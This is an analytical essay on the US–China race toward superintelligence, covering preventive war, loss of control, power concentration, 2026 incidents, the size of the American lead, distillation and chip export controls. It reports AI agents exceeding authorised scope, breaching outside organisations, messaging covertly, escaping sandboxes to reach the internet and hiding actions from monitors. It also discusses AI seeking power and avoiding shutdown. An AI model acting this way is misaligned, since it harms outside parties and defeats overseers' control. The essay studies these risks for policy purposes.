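Someone who expects AI to bring only modest military gains can dismiss much of this critique, though that person also has less reason to race. A country that stays out of the race still faces some danger, since China could lose control of a superintelligence it built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that most of the risks are already present if a rival is racing, but argue that American behaviour influences whether China races at all.

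### Why a rival might attack first

Suppose Chinese military planners learn that an American project is a year away from a system that could disable their nuclear missiles. Once the system was finished, China would have no way to resist American demands. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the planners would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action.

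China could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories instead of launching an all-out nuclear strike, hoping that the United States would not risk its own cities in response. But it would have to attack before superintelligence was completed, because a later attack would be useless if superintelligence works as advocates of racing expect. If it doesn't work that way, China would not need to attack at all.

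A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show what superintelligence might do to nuclear deterrence. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of striking. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

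If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize would have to be worth 910 when π is 10 percent, 102 when it is 50 percent, and about 12 when it is 90 percent. Deterrence therefore depends on keeping π low. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to prioritize weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither side would be tempted to launch one. A superintelligence that pushed π towards 100 percent would remove that protection for China, and Chinese planners could anticipate this.

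Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a racing country might avoid an attack. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing to build it. The country might hide its project, but that would be difficult because other governments can watch electricity use, supply chains and the movements of leading researchers. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but they would expect that only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

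Keeping American research safe from Chinese spies also gives China more reason to attack. If the spies can steal it, China can keep pace and the United States loses much of what it raced for. Moving the work to a few heavily guarded sites would make theft harder, but an attacker would then need to destroy fewer sites.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about how real governments would act, because the players already know that the technology could change the world, while a president or general secretary would first have to be convinced of it.

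### Mistakes and short warnings

A war could also start because both sides expect to win, even if neither set out to stop the other's AI project. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft but not AI capability, and the tests that measure it are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect rival governments to reach different conclusions about who is stronger. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its forces.

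AI may also leave leaders less time to discover such mistakes. If autonomous weapons could destroy command posts within minutes, a hotline call between two capitals might come too late. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces would have reason to act on weaker warning signs, even if the fear was unfounded. It might also hand some of the decision to a machine, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system for automating nuclear retaliation. Several countries have since given assurances about human control of nuclear weapons, but a weaker power that was losing ground might be tempted to abandon those assurances.

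Better AI could also make a crisis less dangerous, for example by helping leaders tell a false alarm from a real attack. Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous. Kreps's chapter, "Racing toward clarity", is about how faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. If the ambiguous period is the greater danger, ending it sooner has some appeal. But racing also leaves less time to negotiate rules for what comes next, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to make governments less willing to try.

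### Whether nuclear retaliation would still deter

Attacking American data centres would still mean attacking a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. An attack might also fail to end the rival's programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see strong evidence of it, although a government that sceptical would probably not be racing either.

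In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that push states towards such a war. Another version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies this framework to three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This is probably the best reason to think that Katzke and Futerman overstate the danger.

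Even a low chance of war matters if the war might be nuclear. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy put the chance of it at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

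Burdette and Demelash also find that preventive attacks appear relatively more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as a way to prevent one. If the United States won the race, its government might therefore be the one most tempted to start a war.

The United States could try to reassure China that it would not use a decisive advantage to crush it. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), this would be hard and might take technical breakthroughs if China were already very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and abuse it. If China were unsure, which seems more realistic, partial reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking. Openly seeking "global dominance" in AI makes that reassurance harder to believe.

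### Losing control of the winning system

Unlike nuclear weapons, which need people to operate them, a superintelligence could act on its own. This would make it more valuable militarily, but it would also mean that its developers had to be sure it was pursuing the right goals. Training may give it goals that differ slightly from theirs. It could then have reason to acquire power and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal.

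Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and experts disagree widely. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. But Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI can provide a decisive advantage, losing control of it is both more harmful and more likely. A system able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's. And because that advantage requires a very rapid jump in ability, safety methods designed for one generation of systems might fail on the next before anyone could replace them.

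Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how competition adds to the risk. A developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range that the developer knows how to handle. Safety research extends that range, and testing shows how close the system is to its limit. When the next system would exceed the limit, the developer has to stop until safety research catches up, which is harder to do when competitors could pull ahead in the meantime.

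Fear of disaster may not restrain a country racing to build AGI the way it restrains a nuclear power. In the formula for a nuclear first strike, more damage from retaliation makes a strike less attractive. In the model of an AGI race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the expected damage from a disaster has no effect on when a country deploys AGI. Holding back its own AGI would still leave a country exposed to its rival's AGI, whereas a country that refrains from a nuclear strike can expect to survive.

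That result depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the chance of a disaster. If a pause by one country encouraged the other to pause, or if a second racer added to the danger, a government that feared a worse disaster would have more reason to wait.

A developer also has selfish reasons to keep its AI under control, since customers and armies have little use for a system that ignores instructions. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. This is a good answer to the claim that competitors always gain by cutting corners, though it works better for accidents small enough to learn from than for a disaster with no earlier warning.

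### What happened in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The argument for the change is sensible, since a pause may achieve little if a less careful company takes the lead. But the change is also unusually direct evidence that competition weakens restraint, even at a company that often argues for caution.

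In July, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the breach and reported in August that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

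*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists several more incidents from that summer. OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to leave one another messages, used access keys found online to collect US Census data, and got into a non-public Australian Medicare statistics portal. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

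These were real failures of control, though people could still stop the agents. They are weaker evidence that competition was to blame. OpenAI did test its agents, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test, but the test environment could not contain them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting higher security standards afterwards required substantial engineering work and caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research. A company might well put off such work because it was in a hurry or because it had underestimated its own agents.

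The companies' next actions count against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. Anthropic had admitted in July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

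In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

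OpenAI gave up research time and a product launch though no law required it to. It also accepted continuing costs, including monitoring that adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But its pauses lasted days or weeks, and they followed incidents that had already harmed other organisations. They are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year because of a danger that was still theoretical.

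OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (The Geek, *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026), only about seven weeks after news of the shelved release. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests at the same time.

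Outsiders can't easily judge how much the extra work improved safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time when run without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test itself, and it shelved the next Astra model for going beyond its scope.

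During the September pause, OpenAI also had agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped and reached the internet through flaws that the company then fixed. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but as of October they had not yet verified the repairs.

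### China or another American company?

Little in this record points directly to China. Anthropic's February policy refers to competitors in general, and the company's closest competitors are American. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra compared the model's scores and costs with those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Chan estimates that the best Chinese models are at least several months behind, so a two-week pause would probably have made OpenAI worry more about Anthropic than about DeepSeek.

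China matters more to whether the government will restrain all the companies together. If each company is cutting corners because it fears the others, a single rule can slow them all without changing which is ahead. Trump has repeatedly cited China as a reason not to slow down, and did so again around the time of OpenAI's September pause, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*.

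Competition with China may therefore make American companies less careful mainly by discouraging Washington from regulating them. Even this effect is hard to measure, because the administration has other reasons to dislike regulation. Blaming the race for the summer's failures would require showing that Washington would have imposed stricter rules if there were no race, and that those rules would have prevented the breaches.

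### Power over the winner's own country

Even if the United States avoids a war and builds a superintelligence that does exactly what it is told, some officials or executives will control it. If the system is stronger than every foreign army, as the case for racing assumes, those people will also be stronger than the American army, police and courts. This is why Katzke and Futerman expect a successful project to undermine American democracy.

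The American constitution divides power because, in James Madison's words, "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Congress can refuse to fund an agency, and judges can rule against it, but neither has much effect if nobody can make the agency obey. Even if its leaders didn't plan a dictatorship from the start, a corrupt official, a group of plotters or a successful hacker could take over the AI system later.

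A race increases the risk of concentrated power because it rewards speed and secrecy. Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after Roosevelt died and he became president. A superintelligence project might similarly keep most of Congress uninformed until it was too late to set conditions. Public debate would also take time and give rivals information, so the people running the project could cite national security to justify refusing to explain it.

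A superintelligence would give a president more power at home than nuclear weapons do, because it could arrest judges and run ministries without other people's cooperation. A nuclear missile can't do those jobs, and a president needs other people to launch one. American presidents have commanded enormous nuclear forces for decades and still lose elections, so overwhelming military power doesn't automatically become power at home.

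Competition among American companies offers some protection against concentrated power. As long as several companies have systems of similar strength, none can easily overpower the rest of the country. But a small lead might grow, which is one reason people give for racing. A government worried about Chinese spies might also remove this protection by moving the best researchers and chips into one secure project.

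Other checks would have to be in place before the system became powerful. The law could require officials from different branches of government to approve the system's most dangerous uses. Independent inspectors could examine how developers trained it and what instructions it received. Developers could also train it to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions.

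Each of these checks would be harder to maintain in a race, because approval takes time and every inspector could leak information. Training a system to refuse orders also creates the risk that it will overrule its operators when they are right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against an AI takeover may make misuse by people more likely. An obedient system is less likely to take over, but it is also more useful to a would-be dictator.

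Katzke and Futerman doubt that any limits would hold against a true superintelligence. If they are right, the best Americans could hope for might be an enlightened despot. They may be too pessimistic about weaker systems. Ordinary checks would still have some force if the army, the courts and rival companies could together resist such a system, but it might then be too weak to give the United States the dominance it raced for.

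### The United States could also lose

Rendall and colleagues add that a country can accept all these dangers and still lose the race, since at most one country can win. The winner may not be the most careful country, because AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these are unlikely to beat the leading American companies, but a well-funded competitor with the same attitude might.

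Aschenbrenner wants to spend part of an American lead on safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he doesn't explain how America would reach that position without provoking a Chinese attack, or how it would then make Beijing accept its terms. The plan also needs an American government that wants such a regime, and in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe.

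An American race could also raise the chance of a Chinese victory by persuading China to race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the United States holds back, China has a 30 percent chance of racing and wins half the time if it does. The chance of a Chinese victory is then 15 percent. If an American race doubles the chance that China races to 60 percent, and the United States wins three-quarters of the time when both race, the chance of a Chinese victory is still 15 percent. The United States would have taken on the other risks of racing without becoming more secure. If the United States were far enough ahead to win nine times out of ten, the chance of a Chinese victory would fall to 6 percent.

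## How large the American lead is and how it leaks

Racing protects the United States from a Chinese victory much better if the country starts with a large lead. Estimates of the lead published in 2026 range from two to nine months, and Stanford University's annual AI Index called the gap "effectively closed". These assessments differ partly because "lead" can mean how many months ago American models could first do what Chinese models do now, the difference between their scores on the same test, or the ratio of the two countries' computing power. Compute is only one ingredient of good models, so a country can have many times its rival's compute and still be only half a year ahead.

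### Months and scores

Estimates of the lead in months nearly always measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models are at now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long Chinese developers will need to reach the current American level. The two can differ a lot. If American models have improved twice as fast as Chinese ones for the past six months, a Chinese developer that is six months behind would need a year at its own pace to reach today's American level. The second number matters more to a government deciding whether it can accept a delay, but estimating it requires a forecast.

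Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the gap on cyber tasks has narrowed recently. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July 2026 that the institute estimated two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

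Two other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, except that some Chinese developers keep their models closed. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, got 4.4 months in September by fitting curves to METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete.

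Graylin gives the smallest estimate of the lead. Writing for the Asia Society in 2026, he put it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, without explaining how he measured it. He notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in April. But he also says Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones, so their popularity is poor evidence that they are nearly as good.

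Stanford's conclusion rests partly on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. War on the Rocks reports that the American lead on Arena fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) dates the later figure to March 2026, when Anthropic's top model was in front. These percentages are hard to interpret because Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference in points affects the odds of winning. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage and leave the odds unchanged. The best models score around 1,500, so a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, which under a chess-style formula means winning about 56 percent of the votes. Voters also ask many questions that both models can answer well, which hides differences on harder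 work.

A single release can change how large the American lead appears. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which is programming the parts of a website that users see. In the broader text ranking it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted these results with the lead of six to 12 months that had reassured American policymakers.

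Four months later, news reports described China as falling behind. At the start of September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. By 27 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could reach nine months. Comparing the two gaps directly exaggerates how much China slipped, because the index had added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model invents facts.

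### Models that nobody outside can test

Most of these estimates date a model by its public release. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that this makes the American lead look smaller than it is, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their best models back for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in October and releases it immediately. The releases are six months apart, but the Chinese company reached that level nine months later. The three-month error comes from the difference in waiting times, so it would disappear if the Chinese company also waited three months before release. To correct for this, ChinaTalk adds about two months, its writer's personal estimate, to Epoch's seven-month figure.

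Internal models matter most in the race because a company can use a model to write code for its successor long before customers see it, and a spy agency or an army might get early access too. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, offers a rough check on the size of the lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model of that ability by the end of the year, about eight months later.

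### How much of a lead the chips should buy

American models are only months ahead, which is surprising given how much more compute the United States has. IFP has tried to estimate how much copying shrinks the lead. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting chips the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation removes about 6.5 of those months, relying on scarce evidence such as experiments in which DeepSeek trained small models on R1's outputs. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the average lead Epoch found.

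The arithmetic is easier to check with a simple formula. Assume that every doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months, and a ratio of R gives a lead of

3.25 × log₂ R

The 6.5 months from distillation then equal two doublings. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likewise compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

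The answer depends heavily on which ratio goes into the formula. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* discusses an American advantage of only five to one, and Parrack gives one ratio for the two countries and a much smaller one for a leading American lab against a single Chinese competitor. The last column below applies the formula to each published ratio:

| Compute ratio | What it compares | Source | Implied lead without copying |
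|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | One leading lab in each country | Parrack | 6 months |
| 5 | The two countries | AI Futures Project | 8 months |
| 9 | The two countries | Parrack | 10 months |
| 10 | The two countries | IFP | 11 months |
| 16 | The leading labs | ChinaTalk | 13 months |
| 50 | AI compute each country produces | 80,000 Hours | 18 months |

A 3.5-to-one compute advantage alone predicts roughly the lead that Epoch measured, so distillation isn't needed to explain its size. One reason to use that ratio is that Anthropic can't train a model on OpenAI's chips. The AI Futures Project gives a similar reason for expecting a lead of only three to six months: both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses. The 16-to-one figure seems to combine the chips of each country's leading labs, which would make more sense if the labs shared them.

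If the true lead, counting hidden models, is nine months, then all kinds of copying together account for only four months of the predicted 13. Yet ChinaTalk suspects that the total is larger than IFP's 6.5 months, since Chinese labs gain in other ways too. For example, they can wait a few months and pay much less for the datasets and training exercises that American labs bought at a premium. With a nine-month lead, the larger total could be right only if the compute advantage were worth more than 13 months.

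Other estimates are close to IFP's. IFP's report on automated AI research cites an estimate from the American AI industry that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the lead, but the industry wants the government to act against distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. If all three estimates rely on the same few experiments, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Six or seven months is a reasonable guess, but the true figure could be much lower or higher.

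A different explanation for the small gap is that Chinese engineers use their chips better because they have fewer of them. DeepSeek has found ways to make models more efficient, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that such methods help a lab with little compute catch up only if they help it much more than its rivals with more compute. Copying meets that condition because it helps only the lab that is behind. But if an American lab with ten times the compute adopts DeepSeek's method, it still has ten times the compute. Epoch's Anson Ho also sees little reason for labs with less compute to make discoveries faster, ChinaTalk reports, because discoveries come from experiments, which need chips.

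### Distillation on an industrial scale

Distillation has become more valuable because American companies now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from 5 percent in early 2024. In this kind of training, a developer may have to run many failed attempts to get one success. A competitor can collect the successful solutions by asking the finished model for them. In a study that Hindustan Times describes, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 percent to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, and matching a frontier model takes far more data.

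On 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of distilling its models, and Anthropic made a similar accusation on 23 February, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Anthropic's report was the most detailed of the disclosures. As Toner (2026) summarised it in Senate testimony that April, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions with Claude that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic objected that this broke their terms of service, which makes it a breach of contract.

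Anthropic's September report described a much larger effort, with five Chinese firms collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, mostly for software engineering and other long tasks. Xiaomi instead harvested its own customers' coding sessions. Some of the increase since February may reflect better detection.

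Distillation is also common outside the leading labs. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. Chinese companies were selling software to automate distillation, and Beijing was encouraging distillation as a way to make small, cheap models for factories. When American officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. Later that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounted to theft, and in September US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

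Message counts don't show how much the copying helped. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes distilled data as mostly a way to get a model started, with the large gains coming later from the lab's own reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its writer works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the likely effect of the campaigns in Anthropic's February report very mixed. Neither account rules out a benefit of several months, since a good start can save a lab a lot of expensive trial and error, but both make it hard to infer such a benefit from 180 million messages.

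Distillation also works less well without chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's observation that distilling at scale takes substantial compute. IFP adds that a small model learns less from a very large teacher than a bigger model would, so a company without the chips to train large models can't fully use the answers it collects.

### Trying to stop the copying

American labs have made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models, and run software to detect extraction attempts. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses to answer. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen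 from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences.

Some ways around them already exist. Chinese resellers, known as transfer stations, offer access to Claude through computers abroad, and some also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Training on these reconstructions greatly improved other models. ChinaTalk adds that hiding a model's reasoning protects its coding ability least. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a developer's machine, the developer can see every action, and a Chinese lab can use tests to pick out the code that works. This weakness matters because AI research consists largely of writing software.

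However, a company that learns only from a rival's models will struggle to overtake that rival. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two explanations for the ban, which could both be true. One report said ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap with it but would hardly let ByteDance surpass it.

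tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from China's own compute, researchers and data. The rest includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Today's gap in months reflects both parts together, so it is a poor guide to how fast China would advance if American companies slowed down and left it less to copy.

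### Stealing the model itself

A thief who obtains a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once. Kimi K3's weights, which anyone may download, take up about 1.56 terabytes and would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Parrack argues that the American lead is an illusion if China can steal weights or research secrets, because most or all of it could disappear overnight.

In 2024 researchers at RAND concluded that frontier labs were not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state and would probably need help. IFP's 2026 assessment is that well-resourced state-backed hackers can currently steal model weights and that the companies cannot stop them. Graylin mentions an accidental leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos. Neither incident need have exposed any weights, but the leak gives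 Anthropic reason to worry about deliberate theft by skilled hackers.

IFP wants the government to build a data centre secure enough to resist such attackers. It cites a RAND estimate that a trial facility would cost $37 million to $50 million and a larger one $277 million to $345 million. Both figures are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American technology companies plan to spend on AI. Inconvenience is probably a bigger drawback than the price, since strict security slows down the researchers who use the weights every day.

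Anyone who stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it. Kimi K3, for example, needs at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and several times as many to serve ordinary customers. Research methods are even harder to protect than weights, because employees remember them. ChinaTalk mentions ideas leaking out through house parties in San Francisco, which securing data centres cannot prevent.

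### How American chips reach China

The United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. IFP estimates that it produces 50 to 100 times as much but has only ten times as much available to use. By the formula above, the difference between those ratios shortens the American lead by seven to 11 months, about as much as distillation does or more. This estimate is crude, since China would probably build more chips of its own if it lost access to American ones, but it suggests that China's access to American chips deserves at least as much concern as distillation.

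Chinese companies buy some of the chips legally. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's own chip industry. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards, normally used for gaming and design, fall just below the limits in the export rules.

Smugglers bring other chips into China. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth, replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. IFP also accuses the United States of not enforcing rules meant to stop foundries such as TSMC and Samsung from making AI chips for companies in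 other countries that may be fronts for Chinese buyers.

Renting chips abroad has been the largest channel. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from using the same chips in foreign data centres. Tencent has a deal to rent from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, though most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. The White House has asserted that Moonshot used cloud services to train Kimi K3, the model that supposedly erased the American lead, on the most powerful American chips, Nvidia GB300s located in Thailand.

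By late November 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on how data centres lend computing capacity to Chinese companies, and on 16 November Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Restrictions still pending in the annual defence bill would address some of the remaining gaps. One gap is that China can still buy some immersion lithography machines, which are less advanced than ASML's best but which IFP considers the most important chokepoint in making AI chips.

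### Do the export controls work?

Supporters of export controls think chips are China's main constraint. China has plenty of talented researchers, but it can't buy ASML's best machines. It also doesn't make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need, and American rules have barred it from buying that memory since December 2024. Only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) acknowledges that Chinese hardware has been closing the gap but argues that major bottlenecks remain in chipmaking and software.

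RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that chip export controls hinder Chinese AI development even though they cannot stop every success, such as DeepSeek's. The controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any one training run, because a government or company can collect enough chips for a single impressive model and still have too few to serve millions of users and run thousands of experiments. On this view, a good Chinese model is weak evidence that the controls have failed. The controls are also harder to judge because most people look at the best-known models.

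Graylin doubts that the controls do more good than harm. He observes that the gap shrank while the United States was tightening its controls, and that Chinese developers are adapting their models to Chinese chips and have trained some on them. As China needs fewer American products, the United States will have less to bargain with. The technology analyst Paul Triolo also argues that controls encourage China to develop substitutes and to retaliate. China can do so because it dominates the processing of rare earths that foreign manufacturers need.

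The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap narrowed while Chinese companies could legally rent the best American chips. Leaky controls may have given China a reason to develop substitutes without denying it much compute in the meantime, which would combine the drawbacks of strict controls and open sales. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy H200s also suggests it wants substitutes no matter what Washington sells. Graylin himself says that the limits on chipmaking tools have had some near-term effect and that China's alternatives are still one or two generations behind.

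The autumn of 2026 is a better test, though an early one. After the rental rules tightened, Reuters reported that Zhipu had allegedly delayed its releases for lack of advanced chips, and Bloomberg found data centres in the region with spare computing capacity. Supporters of the controls would expect this. Meanwhile, DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's Ascend chips and their software, as Graylin would expect. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation during the same months, so a larger gap this winter would not by itself show which measure had worked. If DeepSeek can train a frontier model on Huawei chips in 2027, the controls will have delayed China less than their supporters hoped.

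## Whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead

The common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. If Chinese models are seven months behind and American developers stop making progress for eight, China will be a month ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson made this argument on CNN on 13 September 2026, warning that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). In another interview, with NBC, he asked for strict rules to keep AI under control as long as they didn't smother innovation (Infobae, *El presidente de la Cámara de Representantes de EEUU alertó que frenar*, 2026).

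An American slowdown might not shorten the lead by the full length of the delay. Chinese developers might slow down too, because some of their progress comes from following American companies. American developers might also be able to slow down and still move as fast as Chinese ones.

### Amodei's plan and his worry about China

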